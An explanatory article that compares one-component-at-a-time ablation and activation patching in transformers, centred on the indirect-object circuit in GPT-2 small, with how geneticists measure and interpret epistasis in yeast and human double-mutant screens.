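# Non-additive interactions between neural network components and the limits of patching one component at a time

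## Patching a network and knocking out a gene

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of its parts. Their most common experiment is to change only one part and measure what happens to the output. If the output gets much worse, they conclude that the part contributes to the behaviour, and if nothing happens, that it probably does not. Geneticists reason the same way when they disable a gene and observe the effect on the organism. They found that the effect of losing one gene often depends on which other genes are present, a dependence they call epistasis, and they study it by disabling genes in pairs. The parts of a neural network also depend on one another, so researchers who change one part at a time can credit the wrong part or miss one that matters.

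A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change on its own, from a whole layer to a single neuron or one row of a weight matrix.

### How a transformer adds up its components

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

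Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some positions to others. Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a large set of neurons. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. So, at the final position:

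final stream = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

This equation makes it tempting to expect that the effects of removing components also add. They would if every other term stayed fixed. In a running model the other terms move, because each later layer computes its output from a stream that the earlier ones have already changed. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, works through the case of a researcher who adds a vector to the stream partway up. The final stream does not simply shift by that vector, or by any simple function of it. Three steps are responsible:

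- **Attention softmax.** A head scores the tokens it could attend to, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. The weights sum to one, so the effect of raising one token's score depends on all the other scores.
- **MLP neurons.** A neuron's response bends: below some input it may do almost nothing, and above it respond strongly.
- **Normalisation.** Before each layer reads the stream, the model divides it by a measure of its own size. Removing one large contribution therefore rescales all the others.

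The note attributes most of the non-additivity to the MLPs and the normalisation. For example, suppose components A and B each add 1 to the input x of a later step, x is otherwise 0, and the step outputs max(0, x − 1). The output is 1 with both components present and 0 if either or both are removed, so removing both lowers the output by 1, not by the 2 that adding the separate effects would predict. If the step instead outputs min(x, 1), and A and B still add 1 each, removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

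### The indirect object task

Many of the measurements of interacting components come from one model, GPT-2 small, and one task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In the task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, still call it the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a model.

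The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and that the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a difference of 3.56 gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives. A component that boosts every name equally doesn't change it. It also follows the additive structure of the stream, so apart from the final normalisation, a component that writes one logit's worth in favour of "Mary" adds about 1 to the difference whatever the other components write. They note that this fails when a component's own output depends on how far ahead "Mary"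 already is.

Wang and colleagues attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. They call such a set of components, with the connections between them, a circuit. The heads fall into groups by role:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-Inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
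| Name Movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them, which lowers the logit difference |
| Backup Name Movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

The "S" stands for the subject, the repeated name. Researchers name each head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

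### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing its contribution. The researcher runs the model, replaces the component's output with a stand-in value, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Exactly what the experiment removes depends on the stand-in value.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. However, zero is not a neutral value for the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing removes that offset along with the rest of the output. They found the results of zero ablation noisy.

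Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues built the reference set from the same sentence templates, with three unrelated names in place of the original two so that no name repeats. They averaged within each template to keep the grammar constant. An ablated Name Mover still signals that a name is coming, but no longer which one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves what is constant.

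Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, and the researcher averages the results over many such inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which inserts one averaged vector that perhaps no input ever produces. Because the later steps are nonlinear, the effect of the averaged vector can differ from the average of the individual effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

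### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a network on one input but replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different, deliberately chosen input.

1. Choose a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which resembles it but does not. The clean prompt could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted one "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
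2. Run the model on one of the two prompts and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, and overwrite the activation of one component with the saved one.
4. Record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and compare it with the unpatched run.
5. Repeat for the next component. A sweep over every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to find patches that break the behaviour, while denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to find patches that restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and they can rank the same heads differently. Noising is resample ablation with a matched prompt as the source, so, like other ablations, it removes a component's contribution.

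The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what the experiment can find, since a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the researcher replaces "Mary" with "Alice" and leaves both mentions of "John" in place, the heads that detect the repeated name detect the same repetition in both runs. Patching them then does little, even if the behaviour depends heavily on them. Using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt removes the repetition, so patching can show the effect of those heads.

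### Knocking out genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes a protein. A phenotype is an observable trait of an organism, such as how fast it grows. In a knockout experiment, a geneticist deletes or disables a gene and compares the mutant's phenotype with that of the unmodified organism, called the wild type. A single mutant has one gene knocked out, and a double mutant has two.

The most systematic work of this kind uses budding yeast, because researchers can grow thousands of mutant strains side by side and use colony size as the phenotype. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) reviews the results. A consortium of laboratories deleted the yeast genes one at a time and found that about 1,000 are essential for survival and about 5,000 are not. In around 80% of the viable deletion mutants, fitness is less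 than 5% below that of the wild type.

This could mean that most yeast genes do little for growth, or that the cell compensates for each loss by other means, which geneticists call buffering. Single deletions cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans*, a review of work on a related yeast, describes a single mutant's phenotype as the effect of the mutation itself, modified by the genes that remain. An interpretability researcher who ablates one head and sees no change likewise cannot tell whether the head does little or the rest of the network compensates for its loss.

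The comparison is limited because a yeast mutant lives its whole life without the gene and its cells can adjust over many generations, whereas an ablated network is the same trained network with one value overwritten during one run. Any compensation in the network has to happen in the later layers of that run. The network is also much easier to measure, since a researcher can repeat the same prompt with and without a component and get exact numbers, while a biologist has to average noisy measurements across colonies.

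Patching is closer to replacing one amino acid in a protein with another than to deleting a whole gene. Pagano, Toto and colleagues (2021), in *Double Mutant Cycles as a Tool to Address Folding, Binding, and Allostery*, recommend small, conservative replacements, because a drastic one can reorganise the whole protein and hide the local effect. Mean or resample ablation is preferable to zero ablation for much the same reason.

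### Four runs and one number

In genetics, protein chemistry and interpretability, the same experimental design can test whether two parts interact. It needs four measurements: everything intact, A removed, B removed, and both removed. Removing one component at a time provides only the first three.

Let D(A) be the damage from removing A, meaning the output measure in the intact model minus the measure after the ablation. A negative D means that the ablation helped. The interaction term is then

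I(A,B) = D(A and B together) − D(A) − D(B)

If I is zero the effects add. If it is positive, removing both does more damage than the two single removals predict, and the pair is super-additive. If it is negative the pair is sub-additive. The term also has a second reading: it is the damage from removing A once B is already gone, minus the damage from removing A in the intact model. These invented logit differences show each outcome, starting from an intact value of 4.0:

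| Outcome | A removed | B removed | Both removed | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Super-additive | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| Sub-additive | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

The super-additive pair could be two heads that each compensate for the loss of the other. A sweep would rank both near the bottom, although removing them together nearly eliminates the behaviour. The sub-additive pair could be a chain in which A matters only through B, so removing A does no further harm once B is gone.

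However, the sign of I alone does not identify the arrangement. Suppose B suppresses part of what A writes. Removing B raises the logit difference from 4.0 to 5.0, removing A lowers it to 2.0, and removing both also leaves 2.0, because B then has nothing to suppress. The damages are −1.0, 2.0 and 2.0, so I is +1.0, the same sign as for two heads that back each other up.

The sign of an interaction is easy to misread because conventions differ between fields. Pagano and colleagues subtract the single changes from the joint one, as above. *Double and triple thermodynamic mutant cycles*, a study of a bacterial membrane protein, subtracts the joint change from the singles and so gets the opposite sign. Yeast geneticists score fitness instead of damage, so *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors* calls an interaction negative when the double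 mutant is less fit than expected, which corresponds to a positive I. Among interpretability papers, Vaidvanathan and colleagues give their cross-component interaction the same sign as I. So do Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Structure is not mechanism*, who found a super-additive pair of weight-matrix rows in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. From here on, positive I means that the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, whatever sign the original work used. Using the sum as the baseline is also a choice, and it depends on the scale of the output measure.

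A and B can also be sets of components, but we need to know the sizes of their effects to tell whether those effects add. In early tests on the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well after they knocked out any one MLP layer other than the first, but failed completely when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. These results alone don't establish super-additivity. Eleven separate losses of 0.32, each small enough for the model to still perform well, would add up to nearly the whole logit difference of 3.56 without any interaction. If the joint damage did exceed the sum of the single damages, the excess could come from pairs of layers or from a higher-order interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that remains after accounting for single and pair effects.

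## How geneticists measure and interpret interactions between genes

### Two meanings of epistasis

Geneticists use the word epistasis in two senses. The older one comes from William Bateson, who introduced the word in 1909 for cases in which one mutation hides the effect of another. Suppose one enzyme in a plant's petals turns a colourless compound red, and a second enzyme turns the red compound purple. A plant that lacks only the second enzyme has red petals. A plant that lacks the first has white petals whether or not it has the second, because there is no red compound to convert, so a mutation that disables the first enzyme hides the effect of one that disables the second.

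In 1918 Ronald Fisher defined the idea statistically, so that two mutations interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Boucher and Jenna (2013), in *Genetic interaction networks*, trace the modern classes of genetic interaction to this definition. It covers masking as well as pairs of mutations that have little effect separately but a large effect together. To apply it, a geneticist needs to measure a trait and predict its value in the double mutant.

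### The product rule

For yeast the usual trait is fitness, W, the growth rate of a mutant divided by that of the wild type. A value of 1 means normal growth and 0 means none. Collins, Schuldiner and colleagues (2006), in *A strategy for extracting and analyzing large-scale quantitative epistatic interaction data*, define the interaction between mutations a and b as

ε = W_ab − W_a × W_b

The product is the prediction for two mutations that do not interact. If deleting gene a leaves 80% of normal growth and deleting gene b leaves 70%, the double mutant should keep 70% of 80%, or 0.56. Three possible measurements show how the score works:

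- **W_ab = 0.56.** ε is 0, so there is no interaction.
- **W_ab = 0.30.** ε is −0.26. This is a negative interaction, which geneticists also call aggravating or synergistic.
- **W_ab = 0.70.** ε is +0.14, a positive or alleviating interaction. The double mutant grows exactly as well as the mutant without b, so losing a costs nothing once b is gone.

Synthetic lethality is the extreme negative case. If each single mutant has a fitness of 0.98 and the double mutant dies, ε is −0.96. Collins and colleagues warn that a double mutant can be sicker than either single mutant and still belong to any of the three classes. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.60 is less fit than either single mutant in the earlier example, but slightly fitter than expected from the product of their fitnesses.

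Like other scores based on fitness, ε has the opposite sign to the interaction term I.

Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum, because ln(W_a × W_b) = ln W_a + ln W_b. If we define the damage from a mutation as −ln W, the two deletions in the example cause damage of 0.22 and 0.36, and the predicted damage for the pair is 0.58. A double mutant with a fitness of 0.30 has damage of 1.20, so I is +0.62. When the double mutant has a fitness of 0.70, I is −0.22, which exactly cancels the damage from losing a. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* uses this cancellation to define masking on the log scale, so epistasis in Bateson's sense is one particular value of epistasis in Fisher's sense. However, a lethal pair has no finite score on this scale, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

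Terms such as "additive" are unreliable because their meaning depends on the scale. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum*, a 2025 review, describes gene pairs that obey the product rule as additive, which is correct for log fitness but not for fitness itself.

### Four rules for no interaction

Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared four rules that geneticists had used to predict a double mutant's fitness. The last column below shows how each rule scores a double mutant with a fitness of 0.60.

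| Rule | Predicted fitness of the double mutant | Prediction for 0.8 and 0.7 | ε if W_ab is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | the smaller of W_a and W_b | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Product | W_a × W_b | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Log | log₂[(2^W_a − 1)(2^W_b − 1) + 1] | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Additive | W_a + W_b − 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The pair is aggravating under Min and alleviating under the other three. Min is based on the idea that only one process limits growth at a time, so a milder defect in another process doesn't slow growth further.

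The Product, Log and Additive rules each multiply a different measure of fitness, so a geneticist who picks one is choosing the scale on which independent effects should multiply. In the time a wild-type population takes to double, a strain with relative growth rate W grows by a factor of 2^W. Multiplying the growth rates gives the Product rule. Multiplying the population sizes, each relative to the wild type's, gives 2^(W_ab − 1) = 2^(W_a − 1) × 2^(W_b − 1), which simplifies to the Additive rule, W_ab = W_a + W_b − 1. Multiplying the number of new cells per original cell, 2^W − 1, gives the Log rule.

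If damage is measured as lost growth rate, ε under the Additive rule equals −I. The Product prediction is higher than the Additive one by (1 − W_a)(1 − W_b), or 0.06 in the example. The damage from a pair with no interaction under the Product rule is therefore slightly sub-additive.

All four rules agree when either single mutant grows normally, since each then predicts that the double mutant will be as fit as the other single mutant. The synthetic lethality of two harmless deletions therefore does not depend on the rule. Mani and colleagues also found no statistically detectable difference between the rules when both single mutants kept more than 90% of normal fitness. The rules diverge for pairs of sicker mutants. Mani and colleagues rechecked 63 negative interactions from an earlier screen using more precise growth measurements. Under Min, 53 of the 63 still counted as negative, but under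 Product only 21 did. At the time, 52% of the 13,901 negative interactions in the main yeast database came only from studies that had used Min.

To decide between the rules, Mani and colleagues assumed that two randomly chosen genes rarely share a specific function. A good rule should then give an ε near zero for most pairs, and the exceptions should be pairs that do share a function. They tested this on 323 pairs of 26 DNA repair genes, and 35 of those pairs had a known functional link. Twelve pairs interacted under Product or Additive but not under Min, and 10 of those 12 were functionally linked. Min misses these interactions because when one mutation masks the other, the double mutant often has the same fitness as the less fit single mutant, which is also what Min predicts for unrelated genes.

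The Additive rule fails for very sick mutants because it predicts a negative growth rate when W_a and W_b sum to less than 1. Mani and colleagues found 35 such pairs in cells exposed to a DNA-damaging chemical. All 35 double mutants still grew, so all counted as alleviating under Additive, compared with 8 under Product and none under Min.

Much larger data sets have since supported the Product rule. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) applied three of the rules to colony measurements from a collection of over 20 million yeast strains. For pairs whose healthier single mutant had a fitness of 72%, the median error was −0.8% for Product, −16.8% for Min and 9.8% for Additive. These medians describe only the typical pair, and the middle half of the errors still spanned 8 to 10 percentage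 points under every rule.

Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues also used simple models of a growing cell to investigate why growth should follow a product. In one, metabolism supplies precursors and ribosomes assemble them into protein. Each process runs at a rate equal to its efficiency times its share of the cell's protein, and the cell divides its protein so that the two rates match. If both efficiencies are 1 and the shares add up to 1, the growth rate is 0.5. A mutation that halves one efficiency makes the cell move protein to the slower process, and growth falls to 0.33, a fitness of 0.67. Halving both efficiencies gives a fitness of 0.5. Product predicts 0.44, Min 0.67 and Additive 0.33, so Product is closest but not exact. If the cell could not move protein between the two processes, each single mutant and the double mutant would all have a fitness of 0.5, and Min would be exactly right.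 In this model, which rule fits best depends on whether the rest of the system readjusts after a loss.

Geneticists haven't fully settled which rule to use. Eronen, Lindén and colleagues (2010), in *Genome-Wide Scoring of Positive and Negative Epistasis*, found that in one large yeast screen Min was best at identifying known negative interactions, while Product was best for positive ones. They took the known interactions from the same public database, where many of the negative ones came from studies that had used Min, so the test probably favoured Min somewhat. *A mathematical framework for the quantitative analysis of genetic buffering* (2025) proposes adding a "parallel" rule alongside the Product rule.

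### How a double-mutant screen works

Yeast can live as haploid cells, which have one copy of each gene, and two haploid strains can mate. In a synthetic genetic array screen, researchers start with a query strain in which a drug-resistance gene marks the deletion of one gene. They mate it with an array of strains, each of which lacks a different gene and is resistant to a second drug. The mated cells produce haploid offspring, and a medium with both drugs kills those that did not inherit both deletions. The researchers let the surviving double mutants grow for a fixed time and measure the area of each colony. They then repeat the procedure with the next query strain.

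A small colony could result from a negative interaction, or just from one of the single mutants growing slowly. Collins and colleagues therefore correct for the effect of each deletion on its own. They first divide the colony's size by the typical colony size on the plate. Every colony there carries the query deletion, so this removes the query's own effect along with any difference in growing conditions. To correct for the array deletion, they compare the colony with the median of all the double mutants that carry it. They found this more accurate than measuring the single mutant separately, because a small error in that measurement biased the scores of all the mutant's partners. But the median represents a pair without an interaction only if interactions are rare, and it would no longer do so if half of a gene's partners interacted with it.

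Some pairs of genes score low because they are close together on a chromosome, regardless of what the genes do. When each deletion comes from a different parent, the two deletions seldom end up in the same offspring, so few double mutants form and the colony is small. Collins and colleagues discarded all pairs within 50,000 DNA letters of each other. They also used this effect to check their strains, since a correctly labelled deletion should score low with deletions of nearby genes. About 11% of the strains in their original libraries were incorrect.

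Researchers can't delete essential genes for this screen, because a strain without one would die before it could be crossed. They instead use temperature-sensitive versions, whose proteins work poorly at a chosen temperature but don't fail completely. The screen then measures the effect of weakening a gene rather than deleting it, which matters when interpreting the results.

### The yeast maps

In 2010 a group led from the University of Toronto published a map that drew on more than 5 million double mutants, according to Grant in *Networked genes*. The group later extended it to most of the genome, including the essential genes. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, report about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. About 550,000 of the pairs (2.4%) interacted negatively and about 350,000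 (1.5%) positively. An average gene had about 100 negative and 65 positive partners, and essential genes had around five times as many of both as nonessential genes.

Although few pairs of genes interact, interactions affect most genes. Costanzo and colleagues found about 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs among yeast's roughly 5,000 nonessential genes. About 3,300 of those genes, well over half, belong to at least one such pair and so become essential in a strain that already lacks the other gene in the pair.

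A deletion can look harmless because other genes buffer the loss, or because the laboratory did not test the cell in conditions where it needs the gene. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* (Dikicioglu, Pir and Oliver, 2013) describes a study that grew deletion mutants under 1,184 conditions and found that 97% of yeast genes were necessary for optimal growth in at least one of them. Costanzo and colleagues mapped interactions in one strain under one standard condition and found few for about 1,000 genes. They expect other conditions to reveal more.

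Pairs can also be too small a unit. Suppose a cell has three copies of a gene and any one of them is enough. Every single and double mutant then grows normally, every pairwise ε is zero, and the triple mutant dies. To isolate the three-way effect, geneticists subtract what the single and pair effects already predict:

ε_abc = W_abc − W_a W_b W_c − ε_ab W_c − ε_ac W_b − ε_bc W_a

For the three copies this gives −1. Costanzo and colleagues think such cases are common among duplicated genes. They point to one large family of transporter proteins with overlapping functions that had unusually few pairwise interactions, and argue that revealing the rest will take triple mutants. Six thousand genes make about 18 million pairs but 36 billion triples, so researchers can test only a small sample of the triples.

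### Maps of human cells

CRISPR gene editing has made similar screens possible in human cells. A guide RNA directs the editing enzyme to one gene. Researchers add a library of guides to a large pool of cells, so that different cells lose different genes, and then track which guides become rarer as the pool grows. *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) describes such screens in HAP1, a haploid human cell line. The researchers used 222 lines that already lacked a query gene and a library covering 17,297 genes. They tested about 4 million gene pairs and found roughly 89,000 interactions, or a little over 2%. The tested pairs make up about 2.5% of all possible human gene pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026).

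Billmann and colleagues' score is the difference between the log change in a guide's abundance in the query line and the log change in unmodified cells. A score of zero means that the effects of the two gene losses on cell numbers multiply. If the cells grow exponentially, this is the Additive rule for growth rates, whereas the yeast maps use the Product rule. The fractions of interacting pairs in the two species are therefore only roughly comparable.

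Other recent human maps cover fewer genes but test every pair among them. *Comprehensive interrogation of synthetic lethality in the DNA damage response* (2025) covers 149,878 pairs from 548 DNA-repair genes. The researchers reduced the genes' activity without cutting the DNA, because cuts would have triggered the repair response they were studying. *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily* (Wolf, Leippe and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of knocking out pairs of transporter genes in colon cancer cells. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) covers all pairs within two groups of related genes, screened across eight cancer cell lines. Much of this work aims at cancer treatment. If a tumour has lost one gene of a synthetic lethal pair, a drug that blocks the other could kill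 the tumour and spare healthy cells, which still have both.

### From an interaction to a mechanism

An interaction score shows that the effect of losing one gene depends on the loss of another, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Boucher and Jenna point out that two interacting genes need not encode proteins that touch, or even be active in the same cell. Geneticists have still developed rules of thumb for inferring a mechanism from the sign and size of an interaction.

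A negative interaction suggests that two genes work in parallel pathways towards the same end. The cell survives losing either pathway but not both. Negative pairs are functionally related more often than chance would predict. Costanzo and colleagues found some functional connection in 43% of negative pairs of nonessential genes and 56% of those of essential genes.

Essential protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work as a unit, are an exception to the parallel-pathway reading. Of 44 complexes made up mostly of essential genes, 35 were enriched for negative interactions among their own members and none for positive ones. This is probably because the experiment only weakens essential genes. A complex with one weakened part still works, but weakening a second part brings it closer to failure. A negative interaction can therefore come from two pathways that back each other up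 or from two damaged parts of a single pathway.

A positive interaction suggests instead that both genes act in one pathway or complex. Deleting the first gene already stops the pathway, so deleting the second has no further effect. Complexes made up mostly of nonessential genes fit this pattern better, though not strongly. Of 97 such complexes, 20 were enriched for positive interactions and 5 for negative ones.

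Most positive interactions have some other cause. In about three quarters of the positive pairs that Costanzo and colleagues placed in their map of cell function, the two genes' products seem to work in different compartments of the cell. Many of these pairs included a gene that controls the cell cycle. A mutation that slows the cycle can give the cell time to repair a second defect, which then has less effect on growth. Cell-cycle genes and genes that maintain or destroy proteins accounted for 46% of the positive interactions among essential genes.

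In some positive pairs, the second mutation does more than mask the first and makes a sick mutant healthier, which is called suppression. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative analysis of monochromaticity in genetic interaction networks*, distinguish the two by comparing the double mutant with both single mutants. The double mutant resembles the sicker one in masking and the healthier one in suppression. Suppression can occur because the second gene was causing the harm, for instance by acting unchecked after the loss of the first. It can also occur because the second mutation weakens the proteasome, the cell's machine for destroying proteins. This suppresses temperature-sensitive mutations in many unrelated genes, since the mutant proteins may still work a little and a weakened proteasome destroys less of them. Costanzo and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the proteasome's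 positive interactions are suppression of this kind.

Whole groups of genes also do not reliably interact with one sign. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of biological processes did so. An earlier analysis had put the figure for protein complexes at 83%, but they found a flaw in its measure. In data where most interactions are negative, it counted one part of the ribosome as consistent despite 6 negative interactions and 5 positive ones. With a corrected measure, they still found that complexes were more consistent than expected by chance.

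Masking can also show the order of two genes in a pathway, but the geneticist has to know what kind of pathway it is. In the petal example, a plant lacking both enzymes looks like a plant lacking only the first, so the masking gene acts earlier. In a chain of switches, the masking gene acts later. Suppose gene T makes the plant flower and gene R keeps T off. A plant lacking R always flowers, and a plant lacking T never does. A plant lacking both never flowers, because R affects flowering only through T, so T masks R.

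Inferring the order of two genes also requires single mutants that look different. If both single mutants and the double mutant grow equally slowly, the genes probably work together, but their order remains unknown. Mani and colleagues describe 10 such pairs among the DNA-repair genes, 9 of which matched reported interactions between the proteins. Growth screens often cannot determine the order because they record only one number for each mutant.

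Geneticists learn more from a gene's interaction profile, the list of its scores with all the other genes in the screen, than from a single score. Two genes with the same function should depend on the same partners, so their profiles should correlate even if the two genes do not interact with each other. Costanzo and colleagues found that genes with correlations above 0.4 tended to belong to the same pathway or complex. Weaker correlations grouped genes by broader process, and still weaker ones grouped them by cell compartment. They also studied an essential gene of unknown function whose profile resembled those of genes that trim and finish messenger RNA. When they weakened the gene, the cells made errors in that step, as expected from its profile. Collins and colleagues found that profiles grouped related genes less well when they reduced each score to "interacts" or "does not interact",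 so the size of an interaction is informative as well as its presence.

Profiles fail for genes with few interactions, including many duplicated genes with overlapping functions. They are also hard to interpret for genes with many functions. The genes for Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins keep their shape, share partners with genes in so many processes that their profile does not place them in any one group.

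## What counts as no interaction in a network

Whether components A and B interact depends on the output measure the researcher picks, because I(A,B) is zero only if damage adds on that measure. Yeast geneticists make a similar choice when they pick a rule for combining two fitness effects, which they need before they can call a double mutant sicker than expected. The result also depends on the value that replaces an ablated component, on the prompts, and on how the researcher divides the network into components. Changing any of these can create or remove an interaction while the network stays the same.

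### The output scale

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 4, and components A and B each contribute 2 of it. Removing either one leaves a difference of 2, and removing both leaves 0. The damage is 2 for each component alone and 4 for both together, so the interaction I is zero.

Suppose the researcher instead records the probability of the right answer. With two options, this is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference. Removing either component lowers it from 0.982 to 0.881, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The damages are 0.101, 0.101 and 0.482, so I is about +0.28. The two components now appear to back each other up, although neither responds when the other is removed.

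The discrepancy comes from the shape of the curve, which is nearly flat when the model is confident and steep when it is undecided. The first removal uses up the flat part. If other components write against the right answer, so that the model starts out less confident, the same A and B give a different result:

| Intact logit difference | Probability when intact | One removed | Both removed | I in logits | I in probability |
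|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.28 |

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about single components. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring accuracy distorts the effects further. In the top row, the model still prefers the right answer after removing either component alone but is at chance after removing both, so the damages are 0, 0 and 0.5.

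Probabilities are still worth measuring. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which applies patching to multiple-choice questions, points out that they show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales. The logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and makes it less certain will raise the logit difference. The +0.28 matters to someone who wants to know whether removing A and B will change the model's answers, but it isn't evidence of a mechanism that connects A to B.

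### Global epistasis

Geneticists call this kind of interaction global epistasis. The mutations add on a hidden trait, and the experiment measures a curved function g of that trait:

hidden trait = wild-type value + sum of the mutations' effects

measured phenotype = g(hidden trait)

Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025), in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*, trace the idea to Fisher, who called the resulting error "metrical bias". They contrast it with specific epistasis, in which two particular mutations affect each other, for example because they change amino acids that touch.

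In proteins, the hidden trait is often the energy that keeps the molecule folded. If the protein has only a folded and an unfolded state, this energy determines the fraction of molecules that are folded through the same S-shaped curve that turns a two-way logit difference into a probability. A very stable protein can lose some stability with little effect, but a second loss of the same size can then unfold many of the molecules. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* studied part of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme and reports strong signs of epistasis for about 90% of the mutations that didn't destroy the enzyme's function. A model in which mutations have additive effects on stability accounted for most of this epistasis.

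A curve can also produce higher-order interactions. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a gently saturating curve. When they analysed the output as if it were additive, they found interactions among up to four mutations, all of them artefacts. They then developed a way to remove the curve:

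1. Estimate each mutation's average effect across all the genotypes, and add these averages to predict every genotype's phenotype.
2. Plot the measured phenotypes against the predictions. A global curve bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions scatter points around it.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the cloud, use it to convert the measurements back to an additive scale, and compute the interactions again.

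In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, the recovered coefficients matched the true ones with an R² (the share of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.93, compared with 0.24 without the correction. Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven experimental data sets, each covering five or six mutations. Five had a curved scale. In one of these, correcting for the curve shrank two large pair interactions from the original study to almost nothing and changed the sign of 6 of 27 interaction coefficients. But significant higher-order interactions remained in all seven data sets and explained 2.2% to 31% of the variation. Researchers had published these data sets partly because they were interesting, so the figures may not be typical.

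The more flexible a fitted curve is, the more interactions it can remove. Sailer and Harms note that a sufficiently complicated polynomial would absorb all the variation and leave no interactions. Even a simple curve can absorb real ones. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated 12 mutations with additive effects, four specific pair interactions and no global curve. When they plotted the results against an additive prediction, the points still followed a curve, and correcting for it would have hidden the four interactions. Fitting the curve and the pair terms together, as the software in *MoCHI* does, reduces this risk.

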